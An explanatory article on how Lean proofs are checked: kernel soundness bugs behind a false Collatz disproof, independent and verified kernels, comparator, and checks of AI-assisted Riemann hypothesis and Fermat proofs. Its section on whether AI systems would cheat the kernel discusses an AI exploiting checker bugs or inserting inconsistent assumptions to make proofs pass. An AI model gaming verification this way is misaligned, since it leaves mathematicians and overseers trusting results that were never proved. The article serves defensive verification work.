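Larger theorems need a few more rules. A proof of a statement about every whole number *n* is a function that takes *n* and returns a proof for that *n*, so one finite term can cover infinitely many cases. When a proof cites an earlier theorem, the kernel looks up that theorem's statement without rechecking its proof. The kernel can also calculate, so it checks that 2 + 2 = 4 by working out both sides until they are the same expression.

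Users can declare new types by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of a number already built. From this declaration the kernel generates the principle of induction, by which a property holds for every natural number if it holds for zero and, whenever it holds for one number, also holds for the next. A bad declaration could generate a false principle, so the kernel must check each one before accepting it. The bookkeeping for some declarations is intricate, and in July 2026 it turned out to contain a serious fault.

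### Writing a proof and judging it

People rarely write long terms by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that search for a term, and Lean's elaborator, which fills in details the author left out. An AI system can write the tactics, the terms, or both. None of this software has to be right, because the kernel rejects any term that does not fit the statement, whether the error came from a bug in a tactic or a step that an AI system invented. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, explains that a reader can ignore bugs in the search and rely on a relatively small checking program.

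The kernel judges only whether a conclusion follows, so it also matters what a proof assumes. Lean has three standard axioms, which the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* sets out:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, so that one can replace the other anywhere.
- `Classical.choice` produces a member of any type that has one, even if nobody knows how to construct it.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat similar things as equal. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 13 become the same hour.

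Mathematicians routinely use all three kinds of reasoning. But an author can add other axioms, and Lean cannot check whether they are true. Someone who adds a false axiom can prove 2 = 5 in one more line, and the kernel will accept the proof.

The placeholder `sorry`, which lets an author leave a gap in a proof and carry on with the rest, works in a similar way. It uses an axiom, `sorryAx`, that supplies a proof of whatever belongs in the gap. Lean's editor shows two blue ticks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, but the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the ticks appear even if an earlier result the proof relies on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. For a finished proof, it should list nothing beyond the standard three.

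The list can also contain axioms with `_native` in their names, which mean that the proof relies on the output of compiled code. This is faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but it adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base. Extra axioms can be legitimate, since an author may want to assume a published theorem that is too long to formalise. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, accepted that such a case could arise but reckoned that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust, a rule of thumb that explains why people worked to remove the last assumptions from the unit-distance disproof.

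Even a perfect kernel would be useless if Lean's rules led to a contradiction. *Lean4Lean* cites an earlier proof that they do not, provided that ordinary set theory stays consistent when we also assume that certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. So a contradiction in Lean's rules would also produce one in a modest extension of the set theory that mathematicians already use. Hales cites a related 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate between set theory and a type theory close to Lean's. A programming mistake in the kernel is a more practical worry than a contradiction in the rules.

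### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure on any positive whole number eventually gives 1. The procedure halves the number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. In July 2026 the conjecture had been open for nearly a century.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and a slightly old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* records that the bug allowed a false proof that used no axioms, so looking at the axioms would not have helped.

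*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traces the failure to nested types, which are types that appear inside another type in their own declaration. A family tree, for example, consists of a person and a list of smaller family trees, one for each child. To handle this declaration, the kernel builds an auxiliary type, in this case a special list type for family trees. Some container types also carry a label that plays no part in their contents. When the kernel built the auxiliary type for one of these, it dropped the label before checking it, so an author could put an expression of the wrong type in the label. Once a kernel treats an expression as having the wrong type, a proof of something trivial can pass for a proof of something false.

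Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the label. The declaration had to be passed straight to the kernel by a metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean processes a file.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof, and reported the bug. Any statement follows from `False`, so the same bug could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture as well as disproved it. De Moura's team had a fix an hour after the report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, reviewed the fix, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

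Nanoda did not have this bug because it checked the label, but its old version had an unrelated one. An expression such as h.1, which takes one part out of a larger object, records the larger object's type, and the old nanoda did not verify that record. Jeremy Chen had reported this second bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The disproof exploited both bugs by taking an expression that the old nanoda would accept and hiding it in the one place that Lean's kernel did not check.

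According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both bugs were discovered in the same month because AI models had become strong enough to find them.

A third checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for these declarations was ported from the official code. Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean*, the project's own description, says it probably shares some of the kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". Carneiro copied the design because the project aims to prove that the kernel's algorithm follows Lean's rules. In July that proof did not yet cover declarations of new types, and de Moura expects that finishing this part would have exposed the bug.

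Other bugs came to light that summer. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was fixed three days before Kumar published the disproof. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found several more. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five confirmed soundness bugs and one possible one. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of something false. *Lean4Lean* says that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, but Lean 3 did not face the same AI-assisted searches, so it may have had bugs that nobody found.

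### Was the kernel too large?

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, draws a harsher lesson from the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He argues that Lean puts too much into its kernel, the program that everyone has to trust. In Isabelle and the related HOL systems, the kernel contains a few basic rules, and developers construct recursive data types from them. A mistake in that construction cannot make a false statement provable, because the kernel still checks every step. Paulson admits that the work is tedious and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but he recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

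Paulson also doubts that Lean gains much from storing its proofs. The HOL systems do not need to keep a proof once the kernel has accepted the theorem. Lean keeps the whole proof term, which takes a lot of memory, so that another checker can verify it later. Paulson knew of no case of an independent checker catching a soundness error that the main kernel had missed, and noted that nanoda missed this one too.

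Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the bugs Selsam had found. This partly answers Paulson, since it shows that a second checker can catch real faults in the first. But Selsam was looking for bugs, so this is not an example of a second checker exposing a false theorem that mathematicians had believed. Anyone can also recheck a stored proof after a bug has been fixed, to find out whether an old theorem depended on that bug. Paulson's argument leaves out this advantage.

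### How much does a second checker add?

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts 1 per cent of false proofs. If their errors are independent, the probability that both accept a given false proof is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent.

Checkers often have errors in common, because their authors copied code or misread the same rule. If each has an error rate of *p* and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

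*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.01 and ρ = 0.3, this is 0.0001 + 0.00297, or about 0.3 per cent, which is about 31 times the rate for independent checkers. The second checker would catch only about 69 per cent of the first one's mistakes, compared with 99 per cent if the two were independent.

Adding more checkers of the same design may not help much. If a shared fault lets 0.3 per cent of false proofs past all of them, ten checkers will miss those proofs just as two would. Running Lean4lean repeatedly could not have caught the Collatz bug, but running an up-to-date version of nanoda could have.

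The formula describes false proofs that arise by accident, so a calculation such as 0.01 × 0.01 gives no assurance against a deliberate search. An attacker can look for the rare false proof that passes both checkers, as Kumar's disproof did. The attack succeeds only if every checker has a usable bug at the same time and one proof can exploit them all. Independent checkers still help, because the attacker has to find more bugs, and fixing any one of them blocks the attack.

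### Checking the proof outside Lean

A Lean project can run its own code, called metaprograms, while Lean builds it. That code could alter the computer's memory or Lean's stored proof files and make a theorem look proved when the kernel never accepted it. After the Collatz case, some people suggested restricting metaprograms. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could still write the stored files directly. Instead, the kernel should run in a separate process and reject bad declarations without help from the rest of Lean.

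The first step is to export the proof to a plain format that other programs can read. *Export format* explains that users do not have to trust the exporter, because the outside checker displays the statements it has checked. If the exporter changed a theorem, a reader could see the change.

Lean 4.35 added a command, `lake check`, that exports a project and checks it again with the official kernel. It does this inside a sandbox, which limits what the project's code can do to the rest of the computer. With `--paranoid`, it also runs four other kernels and a version of the official one that stops if it detects corrupted memory.

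A tool known as comparator also checks that the proof is for the right theorem. The person who wants the proof writes a "challenge" file with the theorem's statement and a `sorry` in place of its proof. The AI system, or whoever else is trying to prove it, supplies a solution. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, exports it, and confirms three things:

- The statement and all the definitions behind it are the same as in the challenge.
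- Every kernel in use accepts the proof.
- The proof uses only the permitted axioms.

The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. This is a sensible precaution even without any intent to deceive, because a search through millions of approaches may hit a bug by chance.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that Comparator on its own could not stop the Collatz exploit, because the bad declaration survived the export. Users also needed a current version of nanoda or the corrected kernel.

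### Checkers with their own proofs

A more thorough remedy is to prove that a checker never accepts a false theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes first trying something less ambitious, which was to have Claude modify nanoda to justify each step of its work in a simple version of set theory. Any proof that passed would then be safe, even if nobody had proved anything about the checker as a whole. After a few weeks, the modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use.

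Breitner's next checker, con-leche, has a proof that covers every possible input, so it does not need to justify each step. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that the types can be interpreted as sets and the terms as members of those sets. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. This rules out mistakes like the one behind the Collatz case.

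The theorem assumes that the set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, although con-leche is meant to guard against faults in that kernel. This circularity is a limited problem, because a bug in the official kernel would undermine con-leche only if con-leche's proof happened to rely on that bug, and other kernels can check the proof too.

The theorem also concerns con-leche's source code, but the computer runs a compiled program. A compiler can introduce errors, and so can the runtime, the supporting code that handles basic tasks such as arithmetic on large numbers. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits exploited an error of this kind, in a low-level function that cuts up text, to make Lean display its blue ticks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault was outside the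 kernel, so even a perfect proof about the kernel's algorithm would not have removed it.

Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. A tool called Aeneas helped to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime is unlikely to be in Rust's as well, so it should not affect both checkers in the same way.

These are the five kernels that come with Lean:

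| Kernel | Language | Relation to the others | What its authors have proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official kernel | C++ | The original | No complete proof |
| lean4lean | Lean | Follows the official kernel closely | Parts of the algorithm |
| nanoda | Rust | Independent | No proof |
| con-leche | Lean | Has its own consistency proof | Everything it accepts has a model in set theory |
| con-ron | Rust | Translation of con-leche | It follows con-leche's algorithm |

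The five kernels represent at most three independent designs, because lean4lean follows the official kernel and con-ron follows con-leche. For example, a mistake in what con-leche's theorem states would also affect con-ron. Running both con-leche and con-ron is still useful because it protects against faults in the software beneath them.

Con-leche is fast as well as proved correct. De Moura reports that it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists it among the kernels that accepted that proof in November 2026.

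### What users still have to trust

Suppose a proof passes comparator with all five kernels. It could still mislead its readers if something in the trusted base is wrong:

- **The logic.** Lean's rules have to be consistent. The argument for this depends on set theory with inaccessible cardinals.
- **The kernels.** At least one of them has to be right about the proof. A single bug that affected all five, or a separate bug in each, could let a false proof through.
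- **Comparator and the sandbox.** Comparator has to match the statements correctly, and the project's code must not be able to escape or interfere with the result.
- **The computer.** Compilers, the operating system and the hardware have to work. Running the check on different machines, with kernels in different languages, reduces this risk.
- **The challenge file.** The statement and its definitions have to mean what their readers think they mean. More kernels do not help with this at all.

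People can inspect most of this list once and rely on it for many theorems, but they have to examine the challenge file for each new theorem.

A reader who cannot run the check also has to trust whoever did. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. Xena says that he declined to make any claims about the proof until he could see it compile, and that he could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

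### Would an AI system cheat the kernel?

For an AI system under pressure to prove a difficult theorem, exploiting a bug might be easier than finding a proof. Rute raised this possibility at the end of 2025, along with simpler tricks such as slipping in inconsistent assumptions before a theorem, but said such things had been rare so far. By the summer of 2026, AI systems were clearly able to find such bugs, since Hulin and Selsam had both used AI to find them.

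Breitner has not seen an AI system do this without being asked to. In December 2026 he called the concern theoretical and said the apparent examples were publicity stunts, in which people had made an AI agent look sneaky. His view is useful evidence because he works on Lean's checkers and would probably hear about a real case, but it cannot rule out an exploit that nobody has noticed. A false lemma deep inside a million lines of AI-written code might not get the immediate scrutiny that a false proof of a famous conjecture attracts.

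The best way to look for such cases is to recheck old proofs with corrected and independent kernels. This takes a couple of minutes for Mathlib, but some projects are far larger. De Moura mentions one with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the current method of running external kernels does not scale to projects of that size. The Lean FRO is working on more compact export files and on ways to check only the parts of a project that have changed.

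## How was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis checked?

The most prominent use of these checkers so far was on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The zeta function is zero at every negative even number. It also has infinitely many other zeros, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that they all have real part 1/2. This would mean that the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

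On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, with no paper. Alpöge and Claude had drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. The archive has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

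The plan of the proof is much shorter than the proof itself. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three parts. The first and hardest proves an upper bound on certain weighted sums over the primes. The second shows that a zero with real part above 1/2 would contradict that bound. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs any nontrivial zero with real part below 1/2 with one above 1/2, to conclude that all nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2.

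Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions on Xena that people should ask about AI-generated Lean code:

1. Does the formal statement match the intended one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it depend on a bug in the kernel?

### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

No kernel can answer this question, as the Lean Language Reference points out, so people had to read the statement themselves.

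For the main theorem, Alpöge used a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. It says that a complex number *s* has real part 1/2 whenever it meets three conditions:

- `riemannZeta s = 0`, so *s* is a zero of the zeta function.
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`, so *s* is not one of the negative even numbers. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, which makes −2 the first number excluded.
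- `s ≠ 1`.

The third condition is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value there. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that David Loeffler's first version of the statement lacked this condition, and that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the assigned value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the formal statement would have been false even if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The value is about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference.

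*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project for which Loeffler and Michael Stoll built this part of Mathlib. They finished it well before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the definition to make the proof easier. Experts in Lean and in number theory had also reviewed it for their own reasons.

The release contains four more theorems. One restates the Riemann hypothesis in slightly different words. The other three concern Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern primes in arithmetic progressions, such as the primes ending in 7. Alpöge's release uses its own wording for these three, so that wording had received less scrutiny than Mathlib's definition. All five statements, with the definitions written for them, fit in about twenty lines.

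A small change to those lines could make them false. According to one theorem, if a zero of a Dirichlet L-function has real part strictly between 0 and 1, that real part is 1/2. One of these functions equals (1 − 2^(−*s*))ζ(*s*), and its first factor is zero at infinitely many points with real part 0. If the theorem had included the endpoints 0 and 1, those points would have been counterexamples.

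Mathematicians often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about much wider families of L-functions, including those of elliptic curves. Alpöge's theorems do not cover those families, although some descriptions of the release use the term without mentioning this limit.

### Does the code compile?

Alpöge released source code, and compiling it produces the proof terms that a kernel can check. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of this work. According to Sutherland, all 175,187 modules (single files of Lean code) had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release.

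A doctored copy of Mathlib could have changed the meaning of the theorems, so Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official ones and found them identical, byte for byte. Over the following day dozens of other people compiled the archive, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says they all obtained the same exported proof.

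A successful compilation is weaker evidence here than for ordinary Lean code. Maier notes that some of the archive's tactics skip the checks Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel. This is legitimate, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard.

### Does it prove that statement?

A theorem can have the right name and wording but the wrong meaning. Suppose a project replaced Mathlib's zeta function with a function that equals 1 everywhere. The "Riemann hypothesis" for that function is trivially true because it has no zeros. The last line of the project would look the same, and any kernel would accept the proof.

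Comparator is designed to catch this kind of substitution by testing a solution against a trusted challenge file. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Buzzard recommends it for the third and fourth questions. The Lean FRO developed it for competitions in which AI systems submit Lean proofs. According to its documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, it takes each statement in the challenge file and looks up every definition the statement uses, then every definition those use, down to the ones built into Lean. Each must be the same in the solution, so a solution with a fake zeta function would fail. For Alpöge's proof, the challenge file contained the five statements and imported only Mathlib.

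The challenge file alone therefore determines what the theorems mean, and nothing in the 17 million lines can change that. Sutherland's export of the challenge takes up 0.35 gigabytes, compared with 61.6 gigabytes for his export of the proof.

These guarantees depend on a trustworthy challenge file. The documentation warns users not to compile the solution beforehand on the same machine, because malicious code in it could tamper with the challenge. Sutherland had already compiled everything, but his exported challenge had the same cryptographic fingerprint as one that a community project had published. Tampering on his machine would have changed the fingerprint.

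By the evening of 20 November, comparator had matched the statements and found only Lean's three standard axioms. Con-leche's separate program for matching statements also confirmed all five theorems.

Comparator gives a weaker guarantee when the challenge leaves part of the answer blank. For instance, a challenge might ask for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, hoping for "true" or "false". A solution could fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. According to the documentation, someone must always review such answers separately. The challenge for Alpöge's proof had no blanks, so this problem did not arise.

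### Does it depend on a kernel bug?

Only four months had passed since the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, so volunteers ran as many kernels as they could. These are the results that Sutherland had logged by 22:05 UTC on the first day:

| Kernel | What it checked | Result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official kernel | Compiled files, one module at a time | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
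| nanoda | Full export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Full export | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Compiled files, one module at a time | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
| Official kernel | Full export | Still running | No verdict yet |

A declaration is a single definition, theorem or axiom. The con-leche total includes the parts of Mathlib that the proof uses. If both programs kept all their threads busy, con-leche used less than a tenth of nanoda's computing time.

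Some runs hit limits of the tools, but no kernel rejected a step of the proof. Lean4lean reached its limit on the number of steps in five modules and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 could not handle one type declaration in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer con-leche. By 22 November con-ron had accepted the proof as well.

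The kernels that accepted the proof represent three separate designs, so a false proof would have needed a usable bug in the official kernel, another in nanoda, and a third in con-leche or the software beneath it. Maier counts four kernels written independently of Lean's own, which is too many.

Alpöge's archive uses Lean 4.33.1, the last stable version with the fault that Trail of Bits exploited in its nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nanoda does not have the fault because it is written in Rust, and Sutherland's instructions are to build con-leche with a later version of Lean that includes the fix.

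### The unfinished runs

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement expressing "full confidence" in the proof. According to Maier, the official kernel had still not finished checking the full export on the morning of 22 November, and the main comparator run had not finished its kernel stage. Buzzard had said that he was waiting for comparator.

The official kernel uses a single thread, which explains the delay. It took nanoda 28 minutes on 80 threads, so a single-threaded program of similar speed could need as much as 37 hours.

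It is less clear how these runs ended. The joint statement lists the official kernel among the checkers that accepted the export, but a day later Maier listed that run as unfinished. Another volunteer may have finished first, or the statement may refer to the module-by-module check. Indirect evidence also suggests that the full run would pass. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an older formal result to prove Robin's inequality, a bound on the sum of a number's divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A full comparator run accepted the combination. If the combined project contained all of Alpöge's proof, the official kernel must have accepted it there.

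A much shorter proof soon made the question less important. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten version that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a complete comparator run on this version at the University of Waterloo. On 26 November, after five hours, comparator confirmed the five statements, and all six kernels in its `--paranoid` mode accepted the proofs. Waterloo's computers do not allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland ran the same check inside the sandbox and got the same result.

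The Riemann hypothesis needs only one valid proof, so the result for the short version is enough to establish it, though it does not settle whether every line of the original is sound. The two releases also use different versions of Mathlib, and Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland's caution that "we have not checked formally that the two versions are equivalent". Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis reads the same in both, but some lower-level definitions differ. The missing equivalence check matters to anyone who wants to apply the verdict on one release to the other, but the short proof does not depend on the long one.

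### Repeating the checks

Rubinstein had also repeated the main checks on the original archive. By 21 November all the modules had compiled at Waterloo, the official kernel had accepted each of them, and nanoda had accepted the declarations behind the five theorems. Both Rubinstein and Sutherland ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which only started the programs and recorded their output. Its use might worry a sceptic because Anthropic's model also helped to write the proof, but both mathematicians published enough for others to repeat the checks without the agent.

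Repeating the check does not require compiling anything, because Sutherland's exported proof, a 7.7-gigabyte download, already contains every step that a kernel needs. To check it, Comparator needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space, while Con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory. Most laptops have less memory than that, but a university department or anyone willing to rent a server can run the check.

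The version of Lean also matters to anyone who starts from source code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's questions to 26 small Lean files on its own site. Six kernels accepted all of them, but two no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean, and eight theorems now listed an axiom that they had not listed before. In one example, an unchanged one-line proof about even numbers used two axioms under Lean 4.35 and three under Lean 4.36, because the new release derived a supporting fact differently. The theorem was still true, but a reader comparing the two lists might suspect tampering. Sutherland's log avoids this confusion by recording the exact versions and the fingerprints of the files.

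### The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Checking had been harder to arrange two months earlier, when Anthropic announced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Anthropic's proof is about four-fifths the length of Alpöge's. In the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard reports that compiling Anthropic's proof took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, even on the 96-core machine that the company lent him. He then ran comparator, which accepted the proof.

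So the first outside check of Anthropic's proof ran on a computer that Anthropic provided. There is no sign that this affected the result, and the code is public, but an independent check is more convincing when the checkers use their own equipment. Con-leche has come with Lean since October, which has made borrowing equipment much easier to avoid.

Comparator was also useful because the proof combined separate arguments for different exponents. Anthropic's main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. For the smaller odd primes, the proof relies on a formal proof that other mathematicians had already written. Comparator tests the complete statement, so the run would have stopped if the proof had missed an exponent.

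Mathematicians had little doubt about Fermat's Last Theorem by the time AI software completed a formal proof of it. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, recalls that Andrew Wiles's first version, from 1993, contained an error, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired. The proof published in 1995 had 129 pages and took months to verify. Buzzard was already 99.9 per cent sure that it was right, and found that the formal version followed the early literature faithfully and added no new mathematics. Experts had no earlier proof of the Riemann hypothesis to compare with Alpöge's, and in the first days nobody could explain the whole argument. Confidence in the proof therefore came almost entirely from reading about twenty lines and from the kernels' checks.

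## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Few formal statements get as much scrutiny as the twenty lines in Alpöge's release, and a kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. In Xena's November post, Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for any of Lean's natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because compiling only shows that a statement is meaningful.

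For a reader who insists on a proof, a true statement that is too weak is more dangerous than a false one, because the false one can't be proved. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, attains its maximum, meaning there is a point *x* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every point *y*. Suppose a translator swaps the order and writes that for every *y* there is an *x* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*). Choosing *x* = *y* proves this for any function, and Lean would accept the proof whatever the theorem was named.

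The mathematician Terence Tao lists the ways a "Lean certificate" written by an unsupervised AI system can be unsatisfactory or even worthless. The proof may add axioms beyond the standard three or rely on malicious metaprograms, and comparator and outside kernels are designed to catch both. The statement may also contain a subtle error that makes it provable on a technicality. Tao considers this a particular risk when an AI system wrote the statement too.

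Sometimes the Lean code states a different theorem from the paper's main one, as it does for about 38 of OpenAI's 290 October results. Readers who see that a paper comes with Lean code can easily assume that its main theorem was proved in Lean.

### When the definitions are missing

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) argues that formal proof makes human oversight practical because people only have to check a short statement. This works well for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement uses only whole numbers and powers. Other statements depend on definitions that Mathlib does not have, so someone has to write them and someone else has to check them.

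Buzzard describes a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The file containing the formal statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means.

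Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. In his view, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the code defined the largest sporadic group, the Monster, incorrectly, the real Monster would be a simple group missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. A proof therefore rules out definitions that leave out a group, but not definitions that include too much. If one "family" accidentally included every simple group, the theorem would be trivial.

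In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) rated the main theorems of 207 recent papers from this leading journal by how hard they would be to state in Lean. For 40 of the papers, Mathlib already had all the necessary definitions. For 30, writing the missing definitions would be a major research project. Mathlib lacks definitions for large parts of modern geometry, so a reader of an AI-generated proof in those areas may have to check thousands of lines of unfamiliar definitions.

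### A true theorem with a wrong proof

AI-generated theorems often come with two proofs, one in Lean and one in ordinary mathematical language. If the Lean statement matches the intended theorem, the Lean proof establishes that the theorem is true, but the ordinary-language proof may still contain errors.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this with the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They wrote a faulty proof in which they factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and claimed that both factors are non-negative. At *x* = 0 that product is −1, while *p*(0) is 1. They then asked ChatGPT to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so the theorem has a formal proof even though the written argument is still wrong.

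AI systems often produce formal proofs by revising a draft until Lean accepts it. This process doesn't compare the draft with the written argument, so an AI system can repair a mistake or switch to an easier method without anyone noticing. In another test by Bastounis and colleagues, the written proof was correct, but ChatGPT replaced it with a simpler one.

They also found mismatches in a much more important proof. OpenAI has announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. Lemma 8.6 of its paper concerns functions on a torus, a square with opposite edges joined. Given such a function *F*, let *N*⁻¹*F* be the function whose derivative in a fixed direction is *F*. The paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of *N*⁻¹*F* using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, but the closest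 theorem in the Lean code uses the first *m* + 5.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up an infinite series. *F* is a sum of waves, each with a frequency *k*, and each bounded derivative of *F* means that the high-frequency waves are smaller by a factor of about |*k*|. Finding *N*⁻¹*F* can lose one such factor. Four more derivatives than the result needs therefore leave terms of size (1 + |*k*|)⁻³, which have a finite sum in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses an existing result for terms that shrink with the fourth power of |*k*|, so it needs one more derivative.

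*F* is smooth, so it has the extra derivative, and the weaker bound was enough for the formal proof. But a mathematician who wanted to use the paper's stronger bound elsewhere would have to rely on the written proof. The researchers found a larger discrepancy in a bound on the pressure, where the Lean version has a different formula and method of proof.

None of this shows that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say they don't claim it is. They also accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and Hales lists the theorem among those with formal proofs. The formal statement also comes from an unusually good source, a public repository of mathematical problems in Lean. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the repository, OpenAI used its statement and changed only details such as imports and notation. Referees still have to check the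 written paper in the usual way before anyone relies on its lemmas.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They describe the task as harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop), which no algorithm can solve.

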